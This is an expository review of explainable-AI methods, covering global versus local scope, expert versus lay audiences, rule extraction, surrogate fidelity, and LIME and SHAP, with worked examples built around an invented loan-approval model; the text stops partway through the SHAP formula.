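# Global and local explanations of AI models, for experts and for lay people

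## Two questions about any explanation: how much it covers and whom it is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and armies use such systems to make or support decisions, and some work in ways that even their builders cannot follow. In response, researchers have developed many explanation methods and, between about 2016 and 2019, published a series of reviews that tried to organize them. Two distinctions recur in those reviews. One is about scope, or how much of a system's behaviour an explanation covers, whether all of it, a single decision, or something between. The other is about audience, and separates the people who build a system from those who use it or are affected by its decisions.

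### A lender's decision tree

A small invented example can define most of the vocabulary. A lender wants a computer to decide on loan applications and has records of past loans. A learning program uses the records to produce a model, a function that takes some facts about an application and returns an output. The facts are the model's features, which here are debt as a share of yearly income, yearly income, and years in the present job. The output is called a prediction, even when it amounts to a decision, as it does here. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes the general method, in which the learning program receives examples, each a list of feature values with the right answer, and builds a function that has to work on cases outside the examples.

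The lender's model is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to an output.

1. If debt exceeds 40% of income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is at least 30,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, approve if the applicant has held the same job for at least five years, and refuse if not.

A loan applicant has debts of 30% of income, an income of 27,000 and two years in their job. Their debts are low enough, but their income is too low for the second rule and they haven't been in the job long enough for the third, so the lender refuses.

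A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. The three rules together are a complete global explanation. A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for one input. In a decision tree, this is the path that the applicant took through the tests. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Paying off debt would not have changed the decision for this applicant, but either an income of 30,000 or five years in the job would have secured the loan, so somebody has to choose which counterfactual to give.

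A feature attribution expresses a local explanation as numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. A crude one for this case would give a feature 1 if changing it alone could have reversed the refusal, and 0 otherwise. Income and years in the job would each get 1, and debt would get 0.

The second question is whom the explanation is for. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, reserve the term expert user for someone who builds or modifies the model. A lay user owns, uses, oversees or is affected by the system without knowing how it was built. The refused applicant is a lay user and, more specifically, an affected person, someone about whom the system makes or supports a decision; the term in EU law is data subject. A loan officer with twenty years in lending who had no part in building the model is a domain expert, but Ras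 and colleagues would still count the officer among the lay users.

Here are the global and the local explanation of the lender's model, each written once for a developer and once for the applicant.

| | For a developer | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global | `debt_ratio > 0.40` → refuse; else `income >= 30000` → approve; else `job_years >= 5` → approve; else refuse | We refuse anyone whose debts come to more than 40% of their yearly income. Everyone else gets a loan if they earn at least 30,000 a year or have been in the same job for at least five years. |
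| Local | Input (0.30, 27000, 2): test 1 false, test 2 false, test 3 false; output: refuse | Your debts were not the problem. We refused because you earn less than 30,000 a year and have been in your job for less than five years. |

Explanations in the same row differ in their wording and in what the reader has to know already, while those in the same column differ in how many applications they cover. Scope and audience are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are useful. For example, a developer looking for a fault may want the path of one odd case, while a person deciding whether to apply is better served by the full set of rules.

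How much an explanation covers and whom it is for are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. Ras and colleagues expect developers to ask how the system's basic processes work, and expect owners, end users and data subjects to ask for local explanations when they suspect that something is wrong with an outcome. That may well describe what most people ask for, but a lay person can also sensibly request a global explanation, as a refused applicant does by asking "what are your rules?"

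### When nobody can read the model

The lender's tree is an easy case because the model is its own global explanation. A model has ante hoc explainability when people can follow it directly because somebody built it that way. Many models lack this property. Suppose the lender switches to a neural network, which passes the features through layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Craven explains why such a model is hard to read. A single weight is easy to understand, but a typical network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of them (Ras and colleagues speak of millions by 2018), and the units in the middle layers combine features, so the effect of income on the output may depend on the job and the debt. The network is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret.

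For a black box, the lender needs a post hoc explanation, one produced after the model is trained. Some methods are model-specific, meaning they rely on the model's internal structure, such as the weights of a network. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. One model-agnostic approach is to feed the network many applications, record its outputs, and train a simple model, called a surrogate model, on the results. The surrogate may imitate the black box everywhere, which makes it a global explanation, or only near one input, which makes it a local one.

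A surrogate's fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the model it imitates. If the two agree on 90 applications out of 100, fidelity is 90%. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of cases in which a model gets the right answer. Because a surrogate is meant to imitate the model, one with perfect fidelity repeats all of the model's mistakes.

### Where the distinctions came from

The distinction between expert and lay audiences has a longer history in AI than the one between global and local explanations. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace it to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with rules supplied by specialists. Early systems explained their conclusions by restating the rules they had applied. By 1984, Wallis and Shortliffe had built a system that adjusted its explanations to how expert users rated themselves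 and how much detail they wanted. Interest in expert systems then declined, and Mueller and colleagues call the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter". The name fits expert systems better than machine learning, because almost all the work that led to today's global and local methods was done in those years.

That work began with rule extraction, the attempt to translate a trained neural network into rules that people can read. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN that builds a decision tree by querying the network. It starts by labelling the training examples with the network's own outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, since every test divides them up further. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that satisfy all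 the tests so far and having the network classify them, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before settling on any test. To decide which part of the tree to grow next, it gives each node *n* the score

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. The node with the highest score is the one where the tree stands to gain most. A branch ends when it almost certainly holds cases of a single class, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

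Across four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, with the lowest agreement on recognising a kind of DNA sequence and the highest on votes in the US Congress. On heart disease, the tree classified 81.8% of test patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard program had learned directly from the data. These are good results for a global surrogate, but they are less comforting to an individual. At 85.7% fidelity, the tree and the network disagree on one case in seven, and in those cases the path through the tree leads to a different decision from the network's, so it cannot explain what the network decided.

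Craven and Shavlik also wrote that designers and end users must both understand how a system reaches its decisions, and they offered both groups the same tree. Their experiments involved no readers. They found comprehensibility difficult to measure, so they counted the tests and symbols in each tree.

Craven already came close to the distinction of scope in his thesis, where he notes that in some fields nobody needs a complete description of the model, but people do want explanations of individual classifications. However, he uses "global" and "local" for a different contrast. His global methods extract rules that link a network's inputs directly to its outputs, while his local methods extract rules for each unit inside the network and then combine them. Both describe the whole network, so both are global in the sense that later became usual.

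*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave rule extraction its standard classification, which has three classes, as summarised by Ras and colleagues. Decompositional methods take the network apart and use its internal structure. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a function to learn from its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods use knowledge of the network's internals to help a learning program that works from its inputs and outputs. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) starts from this scheme, by then called the ADT taxonomy. The taxonomy sorts methods by how far they look inside the model, and so anticipates the split between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. It does not classify them by how much an explanation covers or whom it is for.

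Methods designed specifically to explain single predictions appeared between about 2008 and 2010. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Štrumbelj and Kononenko, published methods that measure how a prediction changes when the model must predict without some of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this for every possible subset of features, to catch cases where features matter only in combination. The amount of computation grows quickly, because three features have 8 subsets and thirty have more than a billion.

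Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took a different route and used the words "local" and "global" much as the field does now. They objected that existing techniques for ranking features gave only an "ensemble view", one answer for all the data at once. Suppose a classifier outputs *p*(*x*), the probability that input *x* belongs to some class. Their explanation of a particular case *x*₀ is the gradient

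∇*p*(*x*) at *x* = *x*₀,

a list with one number per feature. The sign of each number shows whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. This is a feature attribution, and the paper has a good example of what it can catch. The researchers trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds containing a group called an epoxide mostly had positive gradients for it, meaning that more of it made the prediction of harm more likely. In almost all the steroids with an epoxide, the gradient lay just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect, but nobody had told the model. An average over all compounds would have buried the exception.

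The gradient method can fail on a model like the lender's tree. Raising the applicant's income from 27,000 to 27,100 leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and explains nothing. For classifiers that output only a class, Baehrens and colleagues first fit a smoother model that imitates the original, in effect a surrogate, and take its gradients. They also came close to the counterfactual idea, writing that their gradients show "how a data point has to be moved to change its predicted label". But a gradient gives only the direction, so the applicant would learn that more income helps but not that the threshold is 30,000.

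### Why the reviews multiplied

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is the main reason explainable AI grew from a specialist interest into a crowded field. These networks were outperforming other methods at recognising images and processing language, and engineers were putting them into medical imaging and self-driving cars. Mueller and colleagues name two pressures behind the revival of the mid-2010s. Users and outside parties could not tell how the systems reached their decisions, and so might be unable to defend relying on them. Developers often did not understand their own systems either. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable from May 2018, added a third pressure by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

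The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, funded work on explainable AI (XAI). In August 2016 David Gunning presented its planned XAI programme to prospective bidders. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), describe eight to twelve teams developing explainable systems, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, and one more team working on the psychology of explanation. The explanations were meant for end users who depend on the system's decisions, such as an analyst sifting video or an operator directing drones. Gunning's examples of such a user's questions include both a request for a local explanation ("Why did you do that?") and a question about the model's behaviour in general ("When do you fail?").

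The programme started in May 2017 with 11 development teams and was to run for four years. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes its three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn features people can interpret, building models with a more readable structure, and inferring an explainable model from any black box, as TREPAN had done. All three strategies rested on the belief that the most accurate models are the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this belief with a graph they call notional, so the graph is not evidence for it. Craven and Shavlik's networks, however, did outperform the directly learned trees on all four of their data sets.

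The plan also required testing explanations on people, which was more unusual. It compared users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones, none, or a conventional system that could not provide explanations. The measures included users' understanding of individual decisions and, separately, of the overall model.

The literature grew faster than surveys could cover it. Mueller and colleagues, the programme's psychology team, issued the first version of their review in February 2018, and the version released a year later has nearly 200 more references. Reviewing methods for explaining deep networks in 2018, Ras and colleagues found a "plethora" of them but little rigorous effort to map the field, apart from a partial overview and some schemes for purely visual methods.

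## From a hypothesis to a classification: Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, Guidotti and colleagues in 2018

In 2017, a year before Ras and colleagues found so little rigorous mapping of explanation methods, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed drawing such a map by experiment. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wanted researchers to measure which methods help with which tasks and then look for patterns in the results. They guessed that the difference between global and local explanations would be one of those patterns. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues made that difference the main division in a large survey, although nobody had collected the measurements.

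### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized how researchers justified calling a model "interpretable". Some researchers argued that a model was interpretable because it was useful in an application. Others picked a family of models that everyone assumed to be readable, such as lists of rules, and looked for the best model within it. Both approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it", a standard that can't be used to compare two readable models or to tell whether a doctor and a bank auditor need the same kind of interpretability.

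They also doubted that every system needs explaining. Software that sorts letters by postcode doesn't, because its mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that it works. They argued that explanations are needed when people cannot state everything they want from a system. A lender, for example, may want its model to be fair but be unable to list every form of unfairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this incompleteness and distinguished it from uncertainty, which people can quantify. An explanation can help people notice problems they hadn't thought to test for.

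To find out whether an explanation does its job, they describe three levels of evaluation, each cheaper and less direct than the one before.

- In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the explanation try it on their real work, or on part of it. Loan officers might look for wrongful refusals with and without it. An important comparison is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped them.
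- Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, often lay people, but gives them a simplified task. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for understanding, as Craven and Shavlik did when they counted the tests in each tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

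### A matrix of tasks and methods

The proposed map is a matrix in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the US.

With enough cells filled, a technique called matrix factorization, familiar from film recommendations, could look for hidden structure. It gives every task *i* a short list of numbers *u*ᵢ and every method *j* a list *v*ⱼ of the same length, chosen so that the score in each cell is roughly

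*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + … + *u*ᵢₖ*v*ⱼₖ.

In an invented example, each list has two numbers. The task of checking the lender's model for bias gets (0.9, 0.1), and the task of justifying one refusal gets (0.2, 0.8). The method of showing the full set of rules gets (0.8, 0.3), and the method of showing the path of a single case gets (0.1, 0.9). The formula predicts that the rules will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 in the bias check and 0.40 in justifying the refusal, while the single path will score 0.18 and 0.74. A researcher who tried a new task with a few methods could work out the task's list and predict how all the other methods would do.

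The calculation doesn't name these hidden numbers, or latent dimensions, so someone has to look at the tasks that score high on each and guess what they have in common. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer four guesses for tasks. The first is scope. They expect global explanations to matter for scientific understanding and for detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a specific decision. The others are the kind and severity of the incompleteness, the time available, and the user's expertise. If they are right, tasks from different fields could score similarly on these dimensions. For instance, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both involve a quick decision about one case.

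Doshi-Velez and Kim make further guesses about methods, mostly about "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, a concept an expert would recognise, or a typical example, and the number of chunks may matter as much as their form.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use "expertise" mainly to mean experience in the task. A clinician who did not help build a diagnostic model is therefore experienced by their definition, but a lay user by that of Ras and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that such domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know.

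All of these were hypotheses, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing by isolating one factor at a time in cheap human-grounded experiments. But they also advised researchers to start describing their work by these factors immediately, so that the field would have a common vocabulary to refine later. This made it easy to adopt the labels without first testing the hypotheses.

### What the survey changed

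Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list three "dimensions of interpretability", citing Doshi-Velez and Kim: global and local interpretability, time limitation, and the nature of user expertise. The survey drops the word "hypothesis", and it also drops incompleteness, apart from a remark that nobody needs an explanation when nothing important depends on the output.

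The meaning of "scope" also changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term to describe what a task requires, whereas Guidotti and colleagues used it to describe a model. They call a model globally interpretable if a person can "follow the entire reasoning leading to all the different possible outcomes". This is a much higher standard than in the earlier paper, whose example of global knowledge is knowing the key features that govern galaxy formation. A list of the features that matter most on average would fit the earlier description but not the later one, because nobody could use it to trace a single output.

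Guidotti and colleagues had to infer whether each work they reviewed was global or local, because the works only implied it. They found that few works considered the user's expertise and none reported real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Some works instead measured the explanation's size by the depth of a tree or the number of rules, a functionally-grounded proxy that nobody had tested with readers.

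Of the three dimensions, only scope shaped the survey's classification, probably because a surveyor can usually tell from a method's description whether it explains a whole model or a single prediction. Finding out whom the method suits and how long its explanations take to read requires testing it with people.

### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the problem they solve, and define four problems in mathematical notation. A record *x* is a list of feature values, such as the refused applicant's (0.30, 27000, 2). The black box is a function *b*, so *b*(*x*) is its output for that record. *D* is a dataset of records with their correct answers.

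In the model explanation problem, the aim is a procedure *f* that takes the black box and the data and returns a comprehensible global predictor *c*<sub>g</sub>:

*f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*<sub>g</sub>.

This predictor has to imitate *b*. A function ε<sub>g</sub>, the explanator, must also derive a set of readable explanations *E* from the predictor, so that ε<sub>g</sub>(*c*<sub>g</sub>) = *E*. If *b* is the lender's neural network, *f* could be TREPAN, *c*<sub>g</sub> the tree that TREPAN builds, and *E* the tree written out as rules.

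The outcome explanation problem is the local counterpart:

*f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*<sub>l</sub>, and ε<sub>l</sub>(*b*, *c*<sub>l</sub>, *x*) = *e*.

This time the explanator also takes the record *x* and returns one explanation *e* for it, such as a path through a tree.

In both definitions, the procedure *f* takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of object. The outcome definition uses the record *x* only in the last step, so a global surrogate can also solve the outcome problem if someone can read off what it does with a single record. This definition fits LIME poorly, because LIME builds a new simple model around each record and so needs *x* from the start. Neither definition specifies how closely the predictor must imitate the black box, or whether a local predictor must do so only near *x*. The notation captures the idea of explaining by imitation, but most of the distinction between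 global and local is in the surrounding prose.

The third problem, black box inspection, is to produce a visual or textual representation *v* that helps people understand how the black box works or why some outputs are more likely than others, written *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*. A common example is the partial dependence plot. To draw one for the lender's original decision tree, treated as a black box, we set every applicant's income to 20,000, leave their other features alone, and record the share of approvals. We then do the same at 21,000, 22,000 and so on, and plot the results. Suppose 20% of applicants have debts above the limit, 50% have low debts and at least five years in their job, and 30% have low debts but less time in the job. The curve stays at 50% until income reaches 30,000, where it jumps to 80%.

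This curve averages over all the applicants, so it is a global explanation of income's effect. Individual conditional expectation, a variant by Goldstein and colleagues, draws a separate line for each applicant. The lines of heavily indebted applicants stay at refusal, and those of applicants with long service stay at approval. The refused applicant's line jumps from refusal to approval at an income of 30,000, which is both a local and a counterfactual explanation.

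Inspection can therefore be global or local. Guidotti and colleagues define the first two problems by how much the explanation covers, but inspection by the form of the result. For example, they classify the gradients of Baehrens and colleagues as inspection while noting that these explain single outcomes, and they call another method in the same group a global inspection. An inspection also produces no predictor to compare with the black box, so the survey's notion of fidelity doesn't apply to it.

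The last problem, transparent box design, is to use the data alone to build a predictor with ante hoc explainability, such as the lender's original tree. The definition allows the predictor to be comprehensible either globally or locally.

The survey's main table assigns 54 methods to the four problems.

| Problem | Starting point | Result | Scope | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | Black box and data | Readable imitation of the whole model | Global | 22 |
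| Outcome explanation | Black box, data and one record | Explanation of one output | Local | 7 |
| Inspection | Black box and data | Plot or other representation | Either | 13 |
| Transparent design | Data only | Model that people can read directly | Either | 12 |

Nearly half the methods thus belong to problems that leave the scope open, and some placements are debatable. For example, Tolomei and colleagues' method recommends changes that would turn a particular negative prediction into a positive one. That sounds like a counterfactual for one person, but the survey lists it under model explanation. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), a successor survey by members of the same group, reorganised the field by type of explanation and type of data. It kept scope as a label and marked many methods as both global and local.

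### What a fidelity of 92% can hide

Guidotti and colleagues judge an imitation by its fidelity, which in the simplest case is the share of records where *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*). Suppose a surrogate tree agrees with the lender's network on 920 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 92%. If 60 of the 80 disagreements concern one group of 100 applicants, such as people who recently moved to the country, fidelity within that group is only 40%. Among the other 900 applicants, the two models agree on 880, or about 98%. The overall figure of 92% is correct, but it would badly mislead someone in that group who wanted to know whether to rely on the tree's rules.

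Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose measuring this by the maximum fidelity gap from average, which is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity in the worst-served group, here 92 − 40 = 52 percentage points. They applied this measure to local and global surrogates on four datasets, about income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The gaps were smaller than in the invented case but still substantial, with fidelity for disadvantaged groups up to 21% below average. Rebalancing the groups while training the surrogate reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them.

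The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the network approves 10 of the 100 newcomers (10%) and 630 of the other 900 applicants (70%). In all 60 disagreements about newcomers, the network refuses and the tree approves, so the tree approves 70 newcomers. Its 20 errors among the other applicants cancel out, so it approves 70% of them too. An auditor who saw only the tree would therefore miss that the network approves newcomers at a seventh of the rate of other applicants.

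Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference between the surrogate's gap in approval rates and the black box's equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error counts as +1 if only the surrogate approves and −1 if only the black box does. In the example, the average error is +0.6 for newcomers and 0 for everyone else, which accounts for all 60 missing points. If the network instead approved 40 of the newcomers, and the 60 errors were split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, the tree would also approve 40 and would show the lender's unequal approval rates correctly. But fidelity for newcomers would still be 40%, so most of them would receive an explanation of a decision that the network never made.

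### Has anyone filled in the matrix?

Nobody appears to have built the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) still treats it as a proposal and suggests designing explanations around the hypothesised factors instead. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, call testing every combination of explanation and task "impractical".

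Part of the difficulty is that researchers propose new methods far faster than they test them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covered far more papers and found that only 128 of 18,254, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. The search was limited to titles and abstracts, so it will have missed experiments mentioned only in the main text, but even ten times as many would come to just 7%.

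Small pieces of the matrix exist. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with six feature-attribution methods on three image datasets, each representing a different use, which makes 18 cells. Participants studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and then tried to predict new decisions. They did worse with an uninformative explanation than with none. However, since every method tested explains single images, the experiments can't show when a global explanation would be better.

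Some rows may also be hardly worth filling. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates in advance how much an explanation could improve people's performance on a task. It estimated that almost every type of explanation examined could add very little when people judged whether a review was positive or negative.

Nofshin and colleagues came closest to testing the hypotheses directly. To save money, they first experimented on simulated users, which were very small decision trees trained on ten examples, and then recruited people to check the most promising results. The tasks were about imaginary aliens, so that nobody had relevant prior knowledge. Each of the 156 participants who passed the comprehension checks received one of four types of feature attribution for one of three tasks: predicting an output, predicting whether changing one feature would raise or lower the output, or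 checking whether a decision had used a forbidden feature.

The task about changes is relevant to scope. Its model had a steady overall trend with small oscillations. An attribution that is accurate at one point follows the oscillation, while a "robust" one, which varies little between similar inputs, follows the trend. For example, the function *x* + sin 5*x* has a slope of −4 near *x* = 0.63, which suggests that increasing *x* will lower the output, but increasing *x* by 1.26 raises the output by 1.26. The simulation predicted that robust explanations would help most. Across all participants, they significantly outperformed only one of the three alternatives, though they beat all three in the better-scoring half. This fits the idea that "what if" questions require a more global view, even when they concern a single case.

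The study also tested the effect of time, but the support for it is weaker. When participants were timed, no type of explanation had a significant advantage across all of them. Among the better-scoring half, short attributions beat the fully detailed ones but not the other two types. Overall, 7 of the 17 differences predicted by the simulation appeared among all participants, compared with 13 in the better half. The 13 should count for less because the researchers selected the better half using the same scores they then compared. The groups were also small, with a median of ten people each.

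In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues, another group that includes Doshi-Velez, asked 35 explainability experts and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate twelve qualities of explanations for different purposes. The quality closest to scope was completeness, meaning that an explanation covers everything the system uses or carries over to many of its recommendations. On a five-point scale, completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing a model and 4.03 for learning about a subject, but 3.34 for help with a decision, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had guessed. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between systems for loans, medicine, hiring, investment and reoffending, which supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea that purpose can matter more than field. However, with only about seven experts per field, the survey could easily have missed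 a difference, and what people say they want may not be what helps them.

Expertise remains the least settled of the three. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference in how experts' and users' priorities shifted from one purpose to another, but their experts were specialists in explainable AI, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked about experience in the task. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment closer to that question, comparing predictions of reoffending, which participants knew something about, with predictions of forest cover type, which they knew nothing about. But the two tasks differ in much more than familiarity, so a difference in the results could have come from the subject itself.

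## LIME and SHAP: building a picture of the whole model from single predictions

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for producing local explanations. Their developers also wanted to show how a whole model behaves. LIME's developers selected a few explanations for people to read, and SHAP's combined thousands of them into charts.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. They designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to address the first kind of trust. It builds a new local surrogate model for each prediction.

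Suppose a classifier takes a message from an online discussion group and outputs the probability that it is about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME explains one of these outputs in five steps.

1. Represent the message as a list of ones, one for each word in it. The classifier may use quite different features internally, but the explanation will be in words.
2. Make thousands of altered versions by deleting words at random, and put a 0 in the list wherever a word is missing.
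3. Run the classifier on every version and record its outputs.
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than *K* words. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 whenever "Posting" is in the message and 0.3 whenever it isn't, regardless of which other words are missing. LIME then gives "Posting" a coefficient of 0.5 and every other word a coefficient of 0.

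Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*) ].

- *x* is the input, *f* is the black box, and ξ(*x*) is the explanation of *f*(*x*).
- *G* is the family of simple models under consideration, here the linear ones, and *g* is a member of it. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the bracket as small as possible.
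- π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) is the weight of an altered input *z*. *D* is its distance from *x*, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- *L* is the weighted error, the sum of π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² over all the altered inputs, where *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros for *z*.
- Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Here it is zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more.

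Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects *K* words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients for those words.

A classifier for this task got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, each using at most ten features for any input. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the features the classifier had used.

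However, the explanation depends on what counts as near. The lender's decision tree refused the applicant with an income of 27,000. Suppose we vary only that income. If all the samples lie within 1,000 of 27,000, the tree refuses every one of them and income gets a coefficient of zero, which is no more helpful than the gradient was. If the samples extend 10,000 in each direction, the tree approves those at 30,000 or above, and income gets a positive coefficient. Both results are valid because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) adds that a good width is especially hard to choose when there are many features, and that random sampling can give the same prediction different explanations on different runs.

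### Choosing a few explanations to represent the model

The 2016 LIME paper also contains a method, called submodular pick, for the second problem, whether to trust the model, though reviews such as Bodria and colleagues' tend to label LIME simply as local. People have time to read only a limited number of explanations, *B*, so the method chooses *B* cases whose explanations together involve as many of the important features as possible.

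The explanations go into a table *W* with one row per case and one column per feature. *W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the coefficient that feature *j* received in case *i*. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

*I*ⱼ = √(*W*₁ⱼ + *W*₂ⱼ + … + *W*ₙⱼ).

The coverage *c*(*V*) of a set of cases *V* is the total importance of all features that have a nonzero entry in at least one of those cases:

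*c*(*V*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ · **1**[*W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some *i* in *V*],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Here is an invented example with four loan applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | √9 = 3 | √4 = 2 | √1 = 1 |

With a budget of two, the method first picks A or B, which each add 3 points. The other would then add nothing, because income is already covered, so the method picks C next, which adds 2. The two explanations cover 5 of the 6 points of importance, and neither includes age.

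Checking every set of cases is impractical for a large dataset, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a case adds less the more cases have already been chosen. This guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Income and debt are a sensible selection for someone who wants a quick impression of the model. But an auditor looking for age discrimination needs to see D, which the method picks last because age affected only that applicant, and only slightly. Using absolute values also hides whether a feature counted for or against an applicant. If income counted in favour of A and against B, the two rows would still look alike, and a reader shown A's explanation would not be shown B's.

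Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on people recruited online who were not experts in machine learning. Participants chose between the classifier described above and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The flawed classifier was more accurate on messages from the original collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected websites about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants mostly picked the better classifier from explanations of six messages, and they did so more often when submodular pick had chosen the messages than when they were random. In a second experiment, participants marked words they thought the flawed classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this, averaging 3.6 minutes each, made it much more accurate on the websites, and the selected explanations again worked better than random ones.

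A third experiment used a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing ten predictions, and 3 trusted it after also seeing the explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

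### Dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. In SHAP the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, define the value of feature *i* as

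φᵢ(*f*, *x*) = (1/*M*!) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> [ *f*<sub>*x*</sub>(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*<sub>*x*</sub>(*P*) ].

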